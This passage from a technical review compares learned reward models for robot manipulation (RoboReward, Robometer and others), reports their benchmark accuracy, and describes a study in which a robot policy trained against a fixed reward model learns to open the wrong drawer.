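An implicit reward is defined only by comparing two policies, so testing it on a new task requires a policy trained for the right robot and a recording of the robot's commands. An explicit reward model is much easier to test because it usually needs only a video and an instruction. In 2026, several groups tested explicit models on hundreds or thousands of recorded trials. The better models can usually pick out the best of several finished trials, but they often miss failures that look like progress.

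### Grading trials and comparing them

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade videos of finished trials from 1 to 5. A trial gets 1 if nothing relevant to the instruction changed, 3 if it made good progress but broke a major requirement, and 5 if it met every requirement. They chose this scale after a test in simulation, where policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure label. Five grades worked as well as a continuous scale.

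Most of Lee and colleagues' recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. The ones they used are all successes, so they made failures from them. They paired videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 1 if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos off early while keeping the original instruction, so that the task looks half done. A vision-language model then checked that each new label fit the video. They added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies at several sites and score the results. They used the resulting 45,072 graded trials to fine-tune versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters.

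Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained on far more data, over a million trials from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Their model scores progress at every frame, which raises the problem of how to label a failed trial. In a successful cup trial, progress can simply rise from 0 to 1. When the arm drops the cup halfway, nobody has an agreed number for each frame, but it is still clear that the successful trial is better. Robometer therefore learns from both kinds of label, using the sum of three losses:

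$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{progress}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{success}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{preference}}$$

For a demonstration of $T$ frames, the progress loss trains the model to output $t/T$ at frame $t$, using a probability for each of ten bins. The success loss trains it to mark only the last frame as a success. The preference loss trains it to predict which of two videos shows the robot carrying out a given instruction better. Some pairs consist of a success and either a failure or a partial success. Others consist of a video of the right task and a video of a different task, or a normal video and one that partly runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

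The preference part evaluates the two videos together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one trial's score from the other's. The comparisons therefore affect the progress score only through the network that the preference and progress parts share. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also sample the same number of frames from every video, so the model cannot use a trial's length as a clue to its quality. The summed log-ratios in TPO have no such control for length.

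### Benchmark scores and effects on policies

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 trials, after people had checked every label. Their larger model's grades were off by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.89 for the same network before this training, 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. On the RoboArena trials, which contain real failures, training reduced the average error less, from 0.85 to 0.77.

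Robometer's main test used 976 trials from three institutions, none of which were in any tested model's training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to measure how well each model's final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful trials of the same task. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Robometer reached 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The smaller RoboReward model reached 0.50, and Robometer trained on RoboReward's data reached 0.55. More of Robometer's lead over RoboReward therefore came from the larger dataset than from the training method.

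Both groups then used their models to train policies on real robots with DSRL, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. With RoboReward's grades, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. On the same tasks, rewards from a person gave 75% and 90%, and rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 10% and 45%.

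In Robometer's experiments, the π0 policy's success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a 30-point gap is only about two standard errors.

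These experiments show that a reward model can generalise to a new task well enough for a policy to learn that task by practice. Unlike the tests of new positions and backgrounds in earlier sections, they do not measure how the policy performs in conditions it never practised.

### Real failures and manufactured ones

The grades and rankings above mostly concern whether a task got done, but people also care about how it was done. Tian and colleagues compared scores from three reward models with people's scores for real RoboArena trials. ReWiND learns from demonstrations and reversed versions of them, GVL prompts a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score each frame, and Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on task progress. They measured how often each model put two trials of the same task in the same order as people did, where guessing gives 0.5.

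The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking and placing objects. It fell to the low-to-mid 0.6 range for pouring and reorienting objects, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Some of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues add up the scores of all frames, so a slow trial can get a higher total than a quick one.

The models' typical error was to give too much reward. In one video, two robot hands lift a lid and put it on the table, but knock it into a bowl they were instructed to avoid. All three models gave the trial high scores. In another, the robot pours nuts towards a plate and spills some, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Most frames in such trials look like frames from successful ones, and a model trained mainly on successes has had few examples of when to lower its score.

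Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of real failures in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed trial, and the gain was about 10%. To get these scores without a person labelling every frame, they had GVL score a pair of trials ten times and kept an answer whose totals matched the human preference. They tried this only on GVL. The examples showed failures of the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller for tasks with no recorded failures.

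Manufactured failures can replace real ones on some tests but not on others. Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller RoboReward model without some of its data. The table gives the average error in grades.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without videos cut short | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

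The manufactured failures nearly halved the error on the whole benchmark but made no difference on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's real failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow for a general model. That is plausible, but the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were manufactured in the same way, by changing instructions and shortening videos. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model's familiarity with failures made this way.

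In Robometer's experiments, comparisons improved the reward model even without failed trials, and adding failed trials improved it further. Kendall's coefficient on new scenes was 0.31 with progress labels alone. It rose to 0.54 when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues added comparisons with reversed videos and with other tasks, and to 0.64 when they also added failed trials. In a smaller experiment on LIBERO tasks, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92.

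In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object to using reversed videos to represent mistakes because real mistakes look different. A dropped cup falls, tips over and rolls, whereas in a reversed video it glides smoothly back to where it started. They released 3,156 real trials with every mistake marked frame by frame, though mistakes take up only about 1.3% of the frames. Every trial also ends in success, so the dataset covers recovery from mistakes but not failures that the robot cannot undo.

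### Finished trials and single moments

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced a broader comparison of reward models, RRM-Bench-1K, in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. It has 1,117 videos of robot policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, and the failures all arose naturally. Annotators recorded when each part of a task became true and when it stopped being true, so the reference score falls if the robot knocks a book off the shelf after putting it there. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose vision-language models.

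The best evaluators did well on finished trials. Across 28 tasks with both better and worse trials, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete trial 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, and 44% for a random choice. Final scores also work for filtering data. When trials were ranked by Robometer's score, all of the top tenth were complete successes. The figure was 93% for RoboReward and 47% for a random selection.

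Scores for single moments were much less reliable. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared each evaluator's score from one second to the next with the change in the reference score. About 90% of the changes in the reference are rises, so an evaluator can do well just by letting its score go up. The harder part is noticing falls. Four suites of videos concentrate on cases where this matters:

- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right movement without the right result, such as wiping a table and leaving the stain.
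- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot uses the wrong object or destination, or does things in the wrong order.
- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves something and then loses it.
- **Visibility:** the camera does not clearly show the deciding event.

The first column of numbers in the table gives Kendall's coefficient for ranking finished trials across the whole benchmark. The table also gives the F1 score for detecting falls in each suite. An evaluator that finds every fall and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 1. The two general-purpose models at the bottom received each video as a sequence of frames.

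| Evaluator | Ranking finished trials | Action–Effect | Constraint | Reversal | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| VLAC-Cut, 30B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

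How well a model detects falls is a poor predictor of how well it ranks finished trials. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera, but it ranked finished trials worst of these six. It also gave half of the failed trials in the first two suites a final score typical of a complete success, compared with 9% for Robometer and 3% for Flora-Rewarder.

The F1 scores are low partly because of how the reference is labelled. Just over half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, when the labelling rules remove provisional credit. An evaluator that never credited the attempt predicts no fall there, which is counted as a miss. The results on the constraint suite are harder to attribute to the labelling. A dropped cup is visibly a setback, but recognising that a cup is on the wrong plate requires checking the instruction. General-purpose models predicted a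 fall much more often than usual for drops, but only slightly more often for wrong placements.

Reliance on elapsed time explains many of the remaining errors. In most of the 131 trials where progress did not rise steadily to completion, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Robometer's scores did so in 75% of these trials. Developers can easily overlook this problem because a common test of reward models measures how well the score correlates with time in successful trials. A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect result. In Robometer's own experiments, this correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 while the ability to rank trials doubled.

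When the camera view did not show the deciding event, 24 of 26 evaluators became less accurate, and none of them had a way to indicate that a trial could not be judged. Extra cameras helped models built to combine several views.

### A policy that learns to open the wrong drawer

Benchmarks test a reward model on existing trials, but a policy in training produces new trials and learns to repeat the behaviour that scores well. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against Robometer while Robometer stays fixed. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the policy with PPO on 5,040 trials and used the simulator to check which drawer it opened.

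Training with Robometer raised the policy's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised one type of failure, opening the wrong drawer, by 10.9 points. RoboReward had a similar effect, with rises of 5.9 and 11.6 points. Judged by success rate alone, training with either reward model would have appeared to go well. When the same policy trained on the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the range of chance.

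Robometer also looked accurate before training, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure was just 54%. Only about 17% of the failures were of this kind. Most of the others achieved very little and were easy to recognise, which kept the average high. Robometer's scores reflected whether the robot was opening a drawer, but barely reflected whether it was the right one.

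The formula for the best policy under a penalised reward explains why both outcomes grew. If we treat every trial in a group as having the group's average score $\bar r_c$, the new share of group $c$ is

$$p_{\mathrm{new}}(c)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}(c)\,e^{\bar r_c/\beta}}{\sum_{c'}p_{\mathrm{old}}(c')\,e^{\bar r_{c'}/\beta}}$$

The table applies this to the drawer task. The value $\beta=0.5$ is chosen here to roughly match the amount of change that training produced.

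| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share before training | Share by the formula | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 14.1% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Under a mild push toward higher scores, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the trials it can replace, even if another outcome scores higher. Here that average was 0.32, and Robometer scored opening either drawer above it. A gentler push therefore slows the growth of wrong-drawer failures but does not prevent it.

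Researchers can check this rule before training by running the starting policy for 120 to 512 trials, labelling the outcomes, and comparing the average score of wrong-object trials with that of the trials they compete with. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

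The problem carried over to a real arm. With policies trained in simulation, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the simulator's measure. To fix this, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place after each simulated trial, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This fix needs a simulator during training because scenes in real recordings are harder to edit.

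The study covers only two tasks, both with a distractor object nearby, and tests only small single-task policies. Robometer might not cause this harm in a tidy scene with one cup and one plate. Its training data included pairs of videos in which only one matched the instruction. But videos of different tasks usually differ in many ways, so these pairs may teach a model little about telling the middle drawer from the upper one. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of the same action applied to a different object in the same scene.

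### Explicit and implicit rewards compared

Luo and colleagues could find the drawer problem because Robometer is a separate model. They could run it on old trials, look at its scores for one kind of failure, and change its input images. With an implicit reward, one can inspect only the preference pairs before training, because the policy and its reference start out identical and every trial has a reward of zero.

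A separate reward model is also reusable. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer without retraining to pick out useful recordings from an unlabelled collection and to detect failures on an unfamiliar set-up, where its average F1 score was 0.81. A reward model can also score several qualities of the same trial. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to name qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and compare trials on each one separately. They trained a single reward model to score each quality, then trained a policy by imitation with these scores as an extra input, much as RECAP uses its advantage labels. Their policies succeeded 38 percentage points more often than policies trained on success labels or on a single overall preference.

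No comparable figures exist for implicit rewards. Liang, Lin and colleagues leave a policy's own action probabilities out of their survey because these describe what is probable, not whether the task is done. The survey does list GRAPE's ranking score, but that score is explicit. RoboArena would allow a fair test because it stores the robot's commands along with the videos and people's scores. A TPO-trained policy for the same type of robot could score those trials, and researchers could compare its agreement with people to the explicit models' 0.72 to 0.77.

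The benchmarks are also relevant to implicit reward modelling, because something has to rank the trials. Explicit models are best at ranking finished trials, which is all that TPO needs. They are worse at the moment-by-moment scoring that some policy training relies on. RECAP's value function also scores each moment, but it learns from attempts at the same task, so the results for general-purpose models may not apply to it. The same goes for WMPO's success classifier. It therefore seems sensible to use a general reward model only to choose the preference pairs.

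But it would not have solved the drawer problem. Suppose Robometer ranked five attempts by the starting policy, scoring the wrong drawer opening as highly as the right one and everything else lower, and TPO trained on the best and worst attempts. The "better" attempt would then show the wrong drawer in about 38% of such groups. TPO would make those movements more likely, so the next round would contain more of them. A reliable check of success, like the one that dominates GRAPE's score, would remove most of these pairs. On a real robot, that check usually requires a person to watch the videos.

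Real failures matter even more for implicit reward modelling. An explicit reward model can learn something from a reversed video because it needs only the images. TPO lowers the probability of the commands in the worse trial, and often no commands would produce what a reversed video shows, such as a spilled drink flowing back into the cup. Changing the instruction is easier to adapt to TPO, since a recording of one task can serve as the worse trial for another. But such a pair only teaches the policy to follow the instruction. To learn that a grip near the rim drops the cup, the policy needs a trial in which that happened.
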